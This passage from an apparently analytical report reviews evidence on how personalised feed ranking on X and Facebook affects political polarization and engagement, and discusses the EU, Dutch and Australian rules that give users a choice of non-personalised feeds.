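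These pooled figures are meant to cover all five rankings but probably describe only the two Uprank Bridging rankings. The paper also reports results for those two combined, and all eight of those estimates for time and engagement match the pooled figures to within 0.001. This is probably because the statistical model compares people with the same enrolment and start dates. The control group's start dates match those of the Uprank Bridging rankings, which began in early September, so most people with the three later rankings had no comparable control users. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of 0.13 minutes on X, compared with the pooled figure of 0.32.

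The separate results are therefore a better guide, and they don't show a trade-off. The two rankings that reduced polarization most, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", hardly changed total time. For both, the confidence intervals exclude losses of more than about 5%. "Diverse Approval" reduced total time the most and had the smallest effect on polarization.

The rise in time on X is the most surprising result, because a platform that ranks for engagement should lose engagement when outsiders change the order of posts. Stray and colleagues infer that X's ranking isn't the best possible even for its own business. If so, X could reduce polarization and increase use at the same time. The team acknowledges in its summary that nobody knows why the rankings had opposite effects on X and Facebook.

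People can spend more time on a platform without enjoying it more. The team measured user experience by asking whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen things that upset them or were bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the fall in user experience. News about opponents may be unpleasant to read even when it reduces dislike of them, and these two rankings also showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization without a significant fall in user experience.

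### What this means for the trade-off

These experiments suggest that a platform may not have to give up engagement to reduce polarization. Some rankings appear to slightly reduce dislike of the other party while people use the platform about as much as before. This is consistent with Baumann and colleagues' theoretical result that a platform can make feeds more varied with little loss of engagement.

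But the claimed trade-off concerns the degree of personalisation, which none of these experiments varied in a controlled way. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, the rest of each person's feed was still the one X had personalised. Add News also used topic to personalise the posts it added. A platform could therefore keep λ high and still reduce hostility at least a little by changing what it rewards. The experiments don't show what would happen to engagement or polarization if a platform lowered λ without changing what it rewards.

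Diverse Approval came closest to testing this, because it drew its replacement posts from one pool shared by all users. This made the political part of people's feeds less personalised, and time on X fell by 17%. The fall in engagement is consistent with the trade-off, but polarization hardly changed. The ranking also changed the sources and tone of the posts, so the fall in time spent may have been unrelated to personalisation.

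The studies also measured dislike of the other party rather than the gap between what the two camps read. A feed could reduce dislike by hiding opponents' posts, as the timeline based on stated preferences partly did, but that would widen the gap.

The platforms still chose most of the posts that the researchers could work with. Twitter users wrote about 400 million posts a day, and each person read a few hundred at most, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The Challenge's extension received only the first 50 or so posts that the platform had already ranked for each user. If all the political posts among them were angry, reordering could not produce a calm one. Adding posts from outside only partly solved this, because the researchers had to collect them from a limited list of sources. The platforms could also keep learning from people's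 reactions to the altered feeds, and might have changed the posts they supplied in response.

The participants in these studies were also unusual, because all three teams recruited Americans who used social media on a computer and would install an extension that recorded their feeds. In the Challenge, fewer than 4% of those who started the screening survey ended up in the sample, 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 40% answered the final survey. The treated and control groups responded at similar rates, so comparing them is probably fair, but the results may not apply to people who mostly scroll on their phones.

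Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommendation system for Bluesky and related apps. It could let researchers choose the candidate posts as well as their order, without relying on a browser extension. But users would choose these feeds themselves, so researchers would still need to assign some users to feeds at random to measure the feeds' effects.

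## Studies of platforms as they operate

Field experiments change the feeds of only a small share of users. When a platform changes its ranking for everybody, researchers can check whether its users changed in a way that other people did not. They can also study a platform's own records of what people see and click on. Both methods offer less control than an experiment, but they capture the feed in normal use, with friends, news outlets and politicians all responding to the ranking.

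### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that product teams would now aim to help people interact with each other rather than find relevant content. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said that news stories people shared and discussed a lot would get a boost, while those people read without sharing or discussing would reach fewer users. Germano and colleagues treat this change as a real-world increase in η, the weight on likes and shares in their model.

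The Facebook Papers, internal documents that became public in 2021, describe part of how Facebook ranked posts. According to the passages that Germano and colleagues quote, one score predicted how many likes, comments and replies a user would exchange with friends after resharing a post, which those friends might then reshare themselves. Facebook called these later reactions "downstream MSI". Posts by news organisations and politicians rose in the ranking mainly through this score. Whether a user would like a newspaper's post mattered little in itself compared with whether they might reshare it and get friends talking.

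Facebook's change differs from the main model in two ways. A highlight in the model is an endorsement, but Facebook also counted comments, which people often write because they object to a post. The change also made feeds more personal, because posts and reactions from people who were not the user's friends counted only 0.3 to 0.5 times as much, so η and λ rose together.

An invented example suggests how much λ might have risen. Suppose 50 of a user's friends and 50 strangers react to a post, and 35 of the friends and 25 of the strangers are on the user's political side. If all reactions count equally, the user's own side supplies 60% of the post's score. If strangers' reactions count 0.4 times as much, it supplies 45 points out of 70, or 64%. Setting λ to about 0.17 in the two-ranking model would have the same effect. This is a fairly small step towards separate rankings, because friends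 from the other side still count in full. The step would be larger for people whose friends nearly all agree with them.

### Did Facebook's users become more polarized?

Germano and colleagues looked for effects of the new ranking in opinion surveys from Italy and the United States. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect by measuring how much more people exposed to the new ranking changed than unexposed people did over the same period. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking.

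The Italian data come from the polling company Ipsos, which did not ask people whether they used Facebook. Germano and colleagues therefore counted people as exposed if they named the internet as one of their main sources for forming political opinions. They compared interviews from the second half of 2017 with interviews from the first half of 2018. They classed people as "non-moderate" if they placed themselves on the left, right, extreme left or extreme right, rather than in the centre, centre-left or centre-right. In the simplest comparison, the non-moderate share rose by 4.9 percentage points among people who relied on the internet and fell by 0.9 points among everyone else, which gives an estimated effect of 5.8 points. The estimate falls to 4.6 points once they allow for regional trends and for the possibility that groups such as older and younger people were changing at different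 rates.

The American data come from six surveys that the Pew Research Center conducted between January 2016 and July 2019. Pew asked about specific platforms, so Germano and colleagues could compare Facebook users with users of other social media. Here "non-moderate" means very liberal or very conservative.

| | Italy, non-moderate position | Italy, affective polarization | United States, non-moderate position |
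|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Estimated effect | +0.046 | +0.067 | +0.072 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.013 to 0.079 | 0.008 to 0.126 | 0.006 to 0.139 |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Responses | 26,558 | 14,837 | 11,234 |

All three estimates have the sign the model predicts, and all are fairly small. The text of the 2026 article describes the Italian increase in affective polarization as about 0.9 of a standard deviation, but the figures in its table give 0.067 ÷ 0.57, or about 0.12.

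Effects of this size do not clearly contradict the experiments that Meta ran with academics in 2020. In the trial that reduced like-minded posts, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the effect on Italians' ideology was smaller than that. Germano and colleagues also note that such trials miss effects that spread through other people. Their own method captures only some of these effects. If angrier posts on Facebook also changed newspaper and television coverage, people who did not use Facebook would be affected too, and comparing them with users would miss any effect the two groups shared.

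### The Italian election and other explanations

Italy held a general election in March 2018, two months after Facebook's announcement. Campaigns intensify political feeling, and this one may have done so more among people who followed politics online than among people who relied on television.

The measure of affective polarization is especially vulnerable to this, because it doesn't ask how people feel about parties. It uses their answers, from 0 to 10, on how likely they are to vote for each one:

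Affective polarization = √[Σ (party's vote share × |likelihood of voting for it − the person's average likelihood|)]

The average in this formula also weights each party by its vote share. Suppose two parties each have half the vote. An undecided voter who answers 6 for one and 4 for the other scores 1. If the voter then makes up their mind, as many people do during a campaign, and answers 10 and 0, the score rises to 2.2, even if they dislike the party they decided against no more than before.

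Germano and colleagues respond to this concern by dropping January to March 2018 and comparing the second half of 2017 with April to December 2018. The estimates rise slightly, to 0.050 for non-moderate positions and 0.080 for affective polarization. But dropping the campaign months does not rule out effects of the campaign, since people who chose a side in February may well have stuck to it in May. In the simplest version of this later comparison, affective polarization rose by 0.26 among people who did not rely on the internet and by 0.34 among those who did. An election effect about 30% stronger among those who relied on the internet would account for the whole difference.

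The result for ideology holds up better against this objection. The non-moderate share hardly changed among people who did not rely on the internet, so there was no large common shift that could have been stronger among internet users. The timing is still ambiguous, because the gap between the groups became statistically clear only in the third month after Facebook's change. Germano and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that a new ranking takes time to change attitudes, which is plausible, but the first clear effect also came at about the time of the election or just after it.

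Using the internet as a stand-in for Facebook could make the estimate too low or too high. About 60% of Italians used Facebook at the time, including almost 80% of internet users, so many people in the comparison group must have used it too. Suppose 80% of the exposed group used Facebook and 40% of the comparison group did. A difference of 4.6 points between the groups would then imply an effect of 11.5 points on each Facebook user, so the published estimate would be too low. But the effect of anything else that changed online in early 2018, such as a party's advertising on YouTube, would also count as an effect of Facebook's ranking.

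The researchers compared people interviewed before January with different people interviewed afterwards, so they did not measure change within individuals. If the campaign led committed partisans to start following politics online, the internet group would have become more extreme without anyone changing their mind.

The American comparison avoids some of these problems, since Pew identified Facebook users directly and no national election fell in the months around the change. But its estimate is less precise and depends more on the researchers' analytical choices. It ranges from 0.044 to 0.073 depending on the controls, and the lowest figure is not statistically significant at the 10% level. When Germano and colleagues leave out the surveys from 2016, an election year, the estimate hardly changes but the confidence interval widens to between −0.02 and 0.16. Before the change, Facebook users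 were about 5 points less likely than comparable users of other platforms to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, and afterwards they were about 2 points more likely. Some of that shift could be due to Facebook's users becoming more like users of other platforms.

The confidence intervals for both countries are probably also too narrow. They account for chance differences between the people who answered, but not for events that affected all Facebook users, or all internet users, at once. With only two groups and one change, there is no way to estimate how often such events alone would produce a gap of this size.

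Even if Facebook's change caused the whole effect, the surveys could not show whether the weight on reactions (η) or the extra personalisation was responsible. Either could explain a rise in non-moderate positions, because η makes people's reading more extreme in the original model, and personalisation does so too in D'Ignazi and colleagues' version. The surveys also recorded only what people think of themselves, not what they read. They are suggestive evidence that Facebook's new ranking as a whole did some harm, but very weak evidence about personalisation alone.

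### How far apart Facebook's users read

Polarization in the main model is a gap in what people read. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) used Facebook records to measure that gap directly for 2019, the year after the MSI change, in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*.

Earlier researchers usually gave every article the average political slant of the outlet that published it. Braghieri and colleagues instead rated each article separately. Two experts scored several thousand articles for slant without knowing which outlets had published them. The team used about 3,000 of these to train a language model, which then scored about a million political articles from roughly 100 American outlets. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' scores on articles held back from training. The model's scores also agreed closely (0.83) with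 the ratings of Ad Fontes Media, an organisation that monitors the press.

About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. The *New York Times*, for example, publishes both left-wing and conservative columnists, and a feed can show each to a different audience.

The team combined these scores with data from Meta on how many liberal, moderate and conservative users saw, clicked on and shared each article. Meta inferred users' politics from the political pages they liked, and the researchers converted these labels into estimates for registered Democrats and Republicans. Their polarization index is

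P = (average slant of Republicans' clicks − average slant of Democrats' clicks) ÷ 5

P is consumption polarization divided by 5, the length of the slant scale, which runs from −2.5 to +2.5. It would be 1 if Republicans read only the most right-wing articles and Democrats only the most left-wing ones.

The index for 2019 was 0.16, equivalent to a gap of 0.78 points on the slant scale, compared with 0.88 points between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. When the researchers gave every article the average slant of its outlet, the index fell to 0.10, so older studies that measured slant by outlet would have missed about a third of the gap.

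Much of this depends on converting Meta's labels into party registration, which required data from Twitter and an assumption about the many users who had no label. Braghieri and colleagues checked the result against independent data from a market-research company, which had tracked the browsing of volunteers whose party registration appears in official records. The index calculated from these volunteers' visits to news articles through Facebook differed by only 3% from the Facebook figure for the same articles and months.

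### What the feed contributes

Two people can read different news because their feeds differ or because they pick different things from similar feeds. To separate these, Braghieri and colleagues calculated the index twice, once for the articles people clicked on and once for all the articles that appeared on their screens. The index was 0.16 for clicks and 0.13 for views. Before rounding, the second is 83% of the first. (Germano and colleagues cite 82%, from an earlier version of the paper.)

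Of the 0.78-point gap in slant between what Republicans and Democrats read, about 0.65 points were already present in the articles they saw. The other 0.13 points came from what they chose to open, so the gap would have been only 17% smaller if people had clicked at random on the articles they saw. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose participants chose videos from their own side only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

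By one estimate, Facebook's feed accounts for 83% of the polarization in news reading. "The feed" here means everything that puts an article on a user's screen, including the friends a person has, the pages they follow and how far they scroll, as well as the order in which Facebook places the posts. Germano and colleagues present the figure as support for a model of ranking, but it does not isolate the effect of Facebook's algorithm.

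Friends alone could explain a lot of it. Braghieri and colleagues estimated what people would see if their feeds contained only articles that their friends had shared:

Average slant seen = Σ (share of friends in each political group × average slant of what that group shares)

Suppose a conservative's friends are 60% conservative, 20% moderate and 20% liberal, and the articles these groups share average +1, 0 and −1. The conservative's feed would average 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. The feed of a liberal with the opposite mix of friends would average −0.4, so the two feeds would be 0.8 points apart even without algorithmic ranking.

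Using real data on friendships and sharing, the team found that friends' posts alone would produce at least 60% of the actual gap in what people see. They call this a lower bound because the formula does not account for the fact that a conservative's liberal friends probably share milder articles than the average liberal does. The friendship data come from a study published in 2015, so the bound would be too low if friends had since become more alike politically, and too high if they had become more mixed.

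Together, the two results imply that friends' sharing alone could account for about half of the gap in reading (60% of 83%). The rest of what the feed contributes comes from ranking, followed pages and everything else. The calculation cannot separate these, and the parts need not sum to the total, because ranking could also narrow a gap that friends create. The 2020 experiment with a chronological feed better shows what ranking adds. Removing Facebook's ranking made feeds only 11% less one-sided.

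Both calculations also take the existing feed as given. Someone who has clicked only on conservative articles for a year may now have a feed that contains nothing else. Anything this person clicks on today will be conservative, and the method attributes this entirely to the feed, even though the user's choices came first. Conversely, people may follow a page because the algorithm once recommended it, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed changed whom its users followed. Braghieri and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such feedback, so the 83% shows where the gap was in 2019 but not what created it.

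### Social media compared with front pages

A large gap on Facebook would be weak evidence about personalisation if people read equally different news elsewhere. The browsing records show how each visit to a news site began, so they allow a comparison. The table below gives the difference in average slant between the news read by registered Republicans and by registered Democrats. It covers all social media and gives each person equal weight, so its figures are not comparable with the 0.78 points for Facebook.

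| How the visit began | Total gap | Gap among articles from the same outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| The outlet's own front page | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Search engine | 0.10 | Close to 0 |

People who went straight to a front page read news that was almost as polarized as what people read through social media, even though editors traditionally give all their readers much the same front page. Republicans and Democrats who went to front pages differed because they chose different outlets, but they read similar articles within each outlet. On social media, they also read different articles from the same outlet. One would expect this additional difference from feeds that deliver articles one at a time, though the estimate of 0.12 is only significant at the 10% level.

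This result is evidence against the stronger claims about personalisation. If Facebook stopped fitting its feed to each user and some people went to their favourite outlets' front pages instead, the gap in their reading might hardly shrink. However, the comparison is not an experiment. People who go directly to a news site are probably more interested in politics than people who come across an article in their feed, and might read one-sided news however they found it. A casual reader might still see a more balanced selection on a front page than in a feed.

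Braghieri and colleagues also provide some evidence on the weight given to sharing. The variance in slant was 64% higher among articles publicly shared at least 100 times than among all the articles that outlets published. Opinion pieces explain part of this. They were more likely than news reports to be strongly slanted (43% against 2%), and they were 31% more common among the widely shared articles than among all published articles. A ranking that rewards sharing will tend to rank such pieces higher. But the study covers a single year, so it can't show whether the MSI change made this pattern stronger.

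### From what is available to what people click on

Before Braghieri and colleagues' work, the largest study of this kind was *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), by González-Bailón and colleagues. It also came out of Meta's collaboration with academics around the 2020 election. It covered about 208 million American adults and tracked which political news was available to them from their friends, pages and groups, which they saw, and which they engaged with. Germano and colleagues report its conclusion that Facebook's ranking amplified ideological segregation.

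This study compares what was available to people with what they saw, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking than the 83% figure does. It still doesn't isolate that effect completely, because what people see also depends on how often they open Facebook and how far they scroll.

Segregation also differs from polarization, because it measures whether liberals and conservatives read different items, whatever those items contain. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper both print the same news agency report, and each camp reads it in its own paper. The camps have no web page in common, so segregation is complete, but the gap in slant is zero because they have read identical words. Conversely, if researchers count only outlets, two camps that visit the same outlets look well mixed even when they read different columnists. Braghieri and colleagues note that González-Bailón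 and colleagues found more separation when they measured by article rather than by outlet. The two studies therefore agree that Facebook users on the left and right read different things, and Braghieri and colleagues add that these differ substantially in slant.

### When a personal feed shows people what they object to

In the main model, users highlight only items close to their own opinions, so a feed that fits a user is full of posts the user agrees with. Research on X suggests that a feed can also fit people by showing them posts that annoy them.

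In a study published in August 2026, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their values, using a standard list of 19, from humility to hedonism, drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They then rated the posts in each person's feeds for the values they expressed, and compared the For You feed with the Following feed. Stanford HAI, a university institute that partly funded the work, reports in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that For You was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, and to X responding to angry reactions by showing more such posts.

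The weights that X published in August 2026 show how this could happen. A reply counts ten times as much as a like, which is why Ana saw the angry immigration post above the dog photograph in the earlier example. An infuriating post can therefore come first even if the user is unlikely to like it, unless the chance of a block, mute or report lowers its rank. The prediction is personal and may be accurate, but it covers only whether the user will reply, not why.

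If a platform counts only signs of agreement when it ranks posts, personalising the feed makes the two political camps' reading more different. If it also rewards arguments, closer personalisation can show users more posts from opponents, so the gap in reading may narrow while the anger grows. Other studies of the same platform roughly match this second case. Milli and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both measured a slightly smaller gap between the camps in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and Milli and colleagues found that the political posts in the algorithmic feed were much angrier. Facebook's 2018 change, which rewarded comments as well as shares, could have had a similar effect.

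Epstein and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect, because a post can agree with someone's politics but not their values. For example, a boastful post from their own party may conflict with their belief in humility. The difference between the feeds may also be partly unrelated to anger. For You includes posts from strangers, whereas people choose the accounts in their Following feed partly because they like what those accounts stand for. Even randomly selected posts from strangers would probably match a user's values less well than posts in the Following feed.

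The researchers compared two feeds, not different degrees of personalisation, so the study's design does not support Stanford HAI's suggestion that feeds drift further from people's values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. To test that idea, they would need to vary how much X knows about each user while keeping the weights on replies and likes constant.

The effect may not be equal across parties. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X showed more anger-provoking posts to self-identified Democrats, for unclear reasons. One possibility is that For You shows Democrats a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed does, as it did in Gauthier and colleagues' data from 2023. Democrats would then have more posts to argue with, and each reply would lead the system to show them more of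 the same.

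## What users say they want, and rules on switching personalisation off

Users who dislike their personalised feed could switch to one that ignores their past behaviour, if the platform offers one. Many Americans tell pollsters they would prefer such a feed, and lawmakers in the European Union and Australia have written rules to make switching easier. But there is little public data on how many people switch. A feed that suits its user may also still be bad for public debate.

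### What people tell pollsters

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans in a 2026 survey preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

Heavy users account for a much larger share of a platform's own data than of a poll's answers. Suppose they are a quarter of the population and spend four hours a day on social media, while everyone else spends half an hour. About 49% of everyone else must then prefer a chronological feed, and 20% an algorithmic one, to match YouGov's overall figures. Weighting each answer by the person's time on social media would shrink the chronological feed's lead from 20 points to less than 4.

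The poll doesn't show why heavy users differ. A feed that fits them well may keep them scrolling, or people who scroll a lot may run out of posts from accounts they follow. Age may also explain part of the difference. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic displays by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. In March 2023, only 38% of under-30s had preferred an algorithm.

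The answers also depend on the question. In YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, another earlier survey, respondents rated several ways of displaying posts. A chronological display, described as putting the newest posts first, was rated very good by 41% and somewhat good by 35%, a total of 76%. YouGov reports that 48% thought algorithmic ordering was a good idea. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have approved of both. Many of those who choose a chronological feed when they have to pick one may therefore not mind an algorithm much.

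The description also mentions only the order of posts. Someone tired of posts from strangers might choose "chronological" to avoid them, and be just as happy with a ranked feed of friends' posts. When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets instead of ranking methods, the users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, though not its political tweets.

A preference for chronological feeds also does not imply support for a law. Change Research (2026) surveyed 1,991 American adults in November and December 2025 and found that 56% opposed a role for the US government in overseeing or regulating major social media platforms.

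### What people choose, and whether it is good for them

In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of the participants who finished had already been using the chronological feed, a rough indication of how many people use one when they have the choice. Of the Americans who picked a feed in YouGov's 2026 poll, 64% picked the chronological one. The figures come from different groups of people, three years apart, and paid volunteers on X are not typical social media users. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that many people who like the idea of a chronological feed don't use one.

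Some of them may never change a setting. Others may try a chronological feed and find that a news outlet's thirty posts bury the one from their sister. Others may prefer one feed on reflection but keep scrolling through another on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

These explanations have different implications for welfare. Suppose a user who says she prefers a chronological feed spends 45 minutes a day on it and 60 on a personalised one. Her poll answer is a poor guide to her interests if she enjoys the extra 15 minutes, but her behaviour is a poor guide if she regrets them. A platform could learn more by giving people each feed for several weeks, in random order, and then asking them to choose.

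A right to switch feeds can correct a mismatch between what the platform supplies and what the user wants. It doesn't deal with externalities, because even a well-informed choice reflects only the user's own interests. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on highlights to address these effects on other people.

### The European duty to offer a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommendation systems, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. Under Article 27, a platform with several options must let users select and change their preferred one at any time, directly from the part of the service where the ranked posts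 appear.

Neither article requires the feed without profiling to be the default or to be chronological. The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* reports that TikTok announced in 2023 that its European feeds without personalisation would show popular local and global videos. TikTok also said it would offer separate chronological feeds of followed accounts and friends. The feed of popular videos resembles the shared ranking in the main model (λ = 0), but the chronological feeds still differ between users.

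The European Commission and national regulators enforce the Act, but Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, tested this duty in a private lawsuit. Meta offered a chronological feed, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it did not display the option prominently, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after the user closed them. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued it in Amsterdam.

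On 2 October 2025, the district court ordered Meta to make two changes to Facebook and Instagram. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Meta had to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible for each type of content, and keep a user's choice when they moved around the app or reopened it. Bits of Freedom had argued, shortly before a national election, that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

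Meta replied that it had already made substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*. It said it could not rebuild its apps in the two weeks the court had allowed, and asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026. EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025) reports that Meta got a limited suspension. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) notes that Meta changed the interface for Dutch users in January.

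One working day before the appeal hearing at the end of that month, Meta withdrew all its substantive objections. Bits of Freedom took this to mean the changes were permanent, which was probably premature. The appeal court upheld the order on 10 March 2026, but Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that Meta said it would challenge the ruling. The order came from preliminary proceedings, which don't finally settle the legal question, and it applies only in the Netherlands.

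### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia plans to make platforms notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, according to *My feed, My Way*, a statement from the Prime Minister of Australia dated 8 September 2026. Users will be able to choose a feed that includes personalised recommendations or one with the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from holding social media accounts.

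The government's description doesn't specify the order of posts, although news reports often call this a move to chronological feeds. A platform could apparently remove strangers' posts but still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, which would keep much of the personalisation.

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November 2026, but platforms don't have to offer users a choice of feed yet. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the vote gave the communications minister the power to make rules on feed choice. The minister's department is consulting on which services to cover and how the controls should work. The broader duty starts after a 12-month transition, in late 2027 at the earliest. The maximum penalty for breaching it is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide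 turnover, whichever is greater.

The September draft of the law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), let the minister require "user empowerment tools", which give users control over features such as recommendations, but did not itself specify a choice of feed, so that would have to come from the rules. It also defined a "recommender feature" as one that selects material using any information associated with a user's account. Read literally, this definition covers even a chronological feed, because the list of accounts someone follows is associated with their account. The rules will therefore need a narrower definition to separate personalised feeds from chronological ones.

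They will also have to cover people who ignore the notification. Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 choose the personalised feed, 20 choose followed accounts and 50 close the notification without reading it. If those 50 keep the personalised feed, 20% of users end up without personalisation. If they get followed accounts instead, the share is 70%.

Critics of the plan have focused on this point. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred personalised feeds to be off unless users ask for them. The Australian Greens and the advocacy group Teach Us Consent want the same. The minister, Anika Wells, has ruled this out. She says in Nukta's *Australia introduces digital duty of care bill to let users opt out* that many Australians enjoy the algorithm or find it useful and will want to choose it, but that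 platforms should offer the choice and respect it.

Reducing polarization is not one of the law's stated purposes. The draft's list of seriously harmful material includes child abuse, threats of violence and support for terrorism, but not one-sided news or hostility between parties. An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) concludes that the duty is unlikely to cover risks to democracy or elections in practice, although these are central to the EU's Act.

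China has had a comparable rule for adults since March 2022. Article 17 of its provisions on algorithmic recommendations requires services to offer users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. In the United States, Change Research notes that federal judges have struck down laws restricting algorithmic feeds even for young users.

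### What the rules are likely to change

These rules change whether an alternative to the personalised feed exists, how hard it is to choose, or which feed opens first, but none of them lowers λ for everyone.

| Rule | What it changes | Likely result | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Users can choose a feed without profiling | λ falls for people who switch | Share of users, and of time spent, on that feed |
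| Dutch court order | Switching takes less effort, and the choice lasts | More people switch and stay switched | Use of that feed in the Netherlands and in neighbouring countries, before and after January 2026 |
| Australia's planned rules | Every user gets a choice of default | More people switch, especially light users | Answers to the notification, and what left-leaning and right-leaning users see before and after it |

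The effects on users as a whole could be small. In the 2020 trial on Facebook, a chronological feed made what people saw 11% less one-sided and cut their time on the platform by about a fifth. If 24% of users switched and responded in the same way, the one-sidedness of feeds overall would fall by less than 3%, and total time by about 5%. Total time would fall less if most of those who switched were light users.

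A feed of popular posts would probably change what each user reads more than a feed of followed accounts would. But fewer people might choose it or stay with it, given how much less time TipTop's users spent on the platform without personalisation. A popularity ranking can still reward extreme posts, because the rules don't cover η, the weight on likes and shares. A feed of followed accounts still includes any accounts that the old algorithm led people to follow, as seems to have happened on X.

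The Dutch order can be used to test whether interface design affects use of the non-profiled feed, because Meta changed its interface in one country while users elsewhere in the EU kept the same legal right under the old design. If use of that feed rose in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, the new design would be the likely reason. Surveys of political attitudes would be much less informative. If an extra 5% of Dutch users switched and each became 0.1 standard deviations less hostile to other parties, average hostility among all Dutch users would fall by 0.005 standard deviations. That is a sixth of the effect Levy detected with more than 17,000 respondents.

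### Objections from platforms and critics

Meta and other platforms say that engagement always falls with a chronological feed, even though users claim to prefer one. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, replies that less scrolling is bad for companies that sell advertising but may be good for society. The field experiments support the platforms' claim about engagement, but they don't show that a chronological feed leaves users worse off.

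Platforms have a better argument about quality, because Facebook's chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources than its usual feed, although Meta's emergency measures may explain part of the difference. But a feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. A platform could rank unreliable sources lower for everybody, or favour posts that both political camps like, without predicting what any one user wants.

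Australia's opposition objected on other grounds, arguing that the penalties could lead platforms to restrict lawful speech. This objection applies more to the law's duties on harmful content than to letting users choose their feed, which removes no posts from the platform.

Others think that a choice of feed gives users too little control. An expert quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* points out that a platform can still collect data about people who have turned recommendations off, and profile them. The expert would make the safer setting the default and limit what ranking systems may optimise for. In the main model, such a limit could change both η and λ, and it would also affect the feeds of people who never open their settings.
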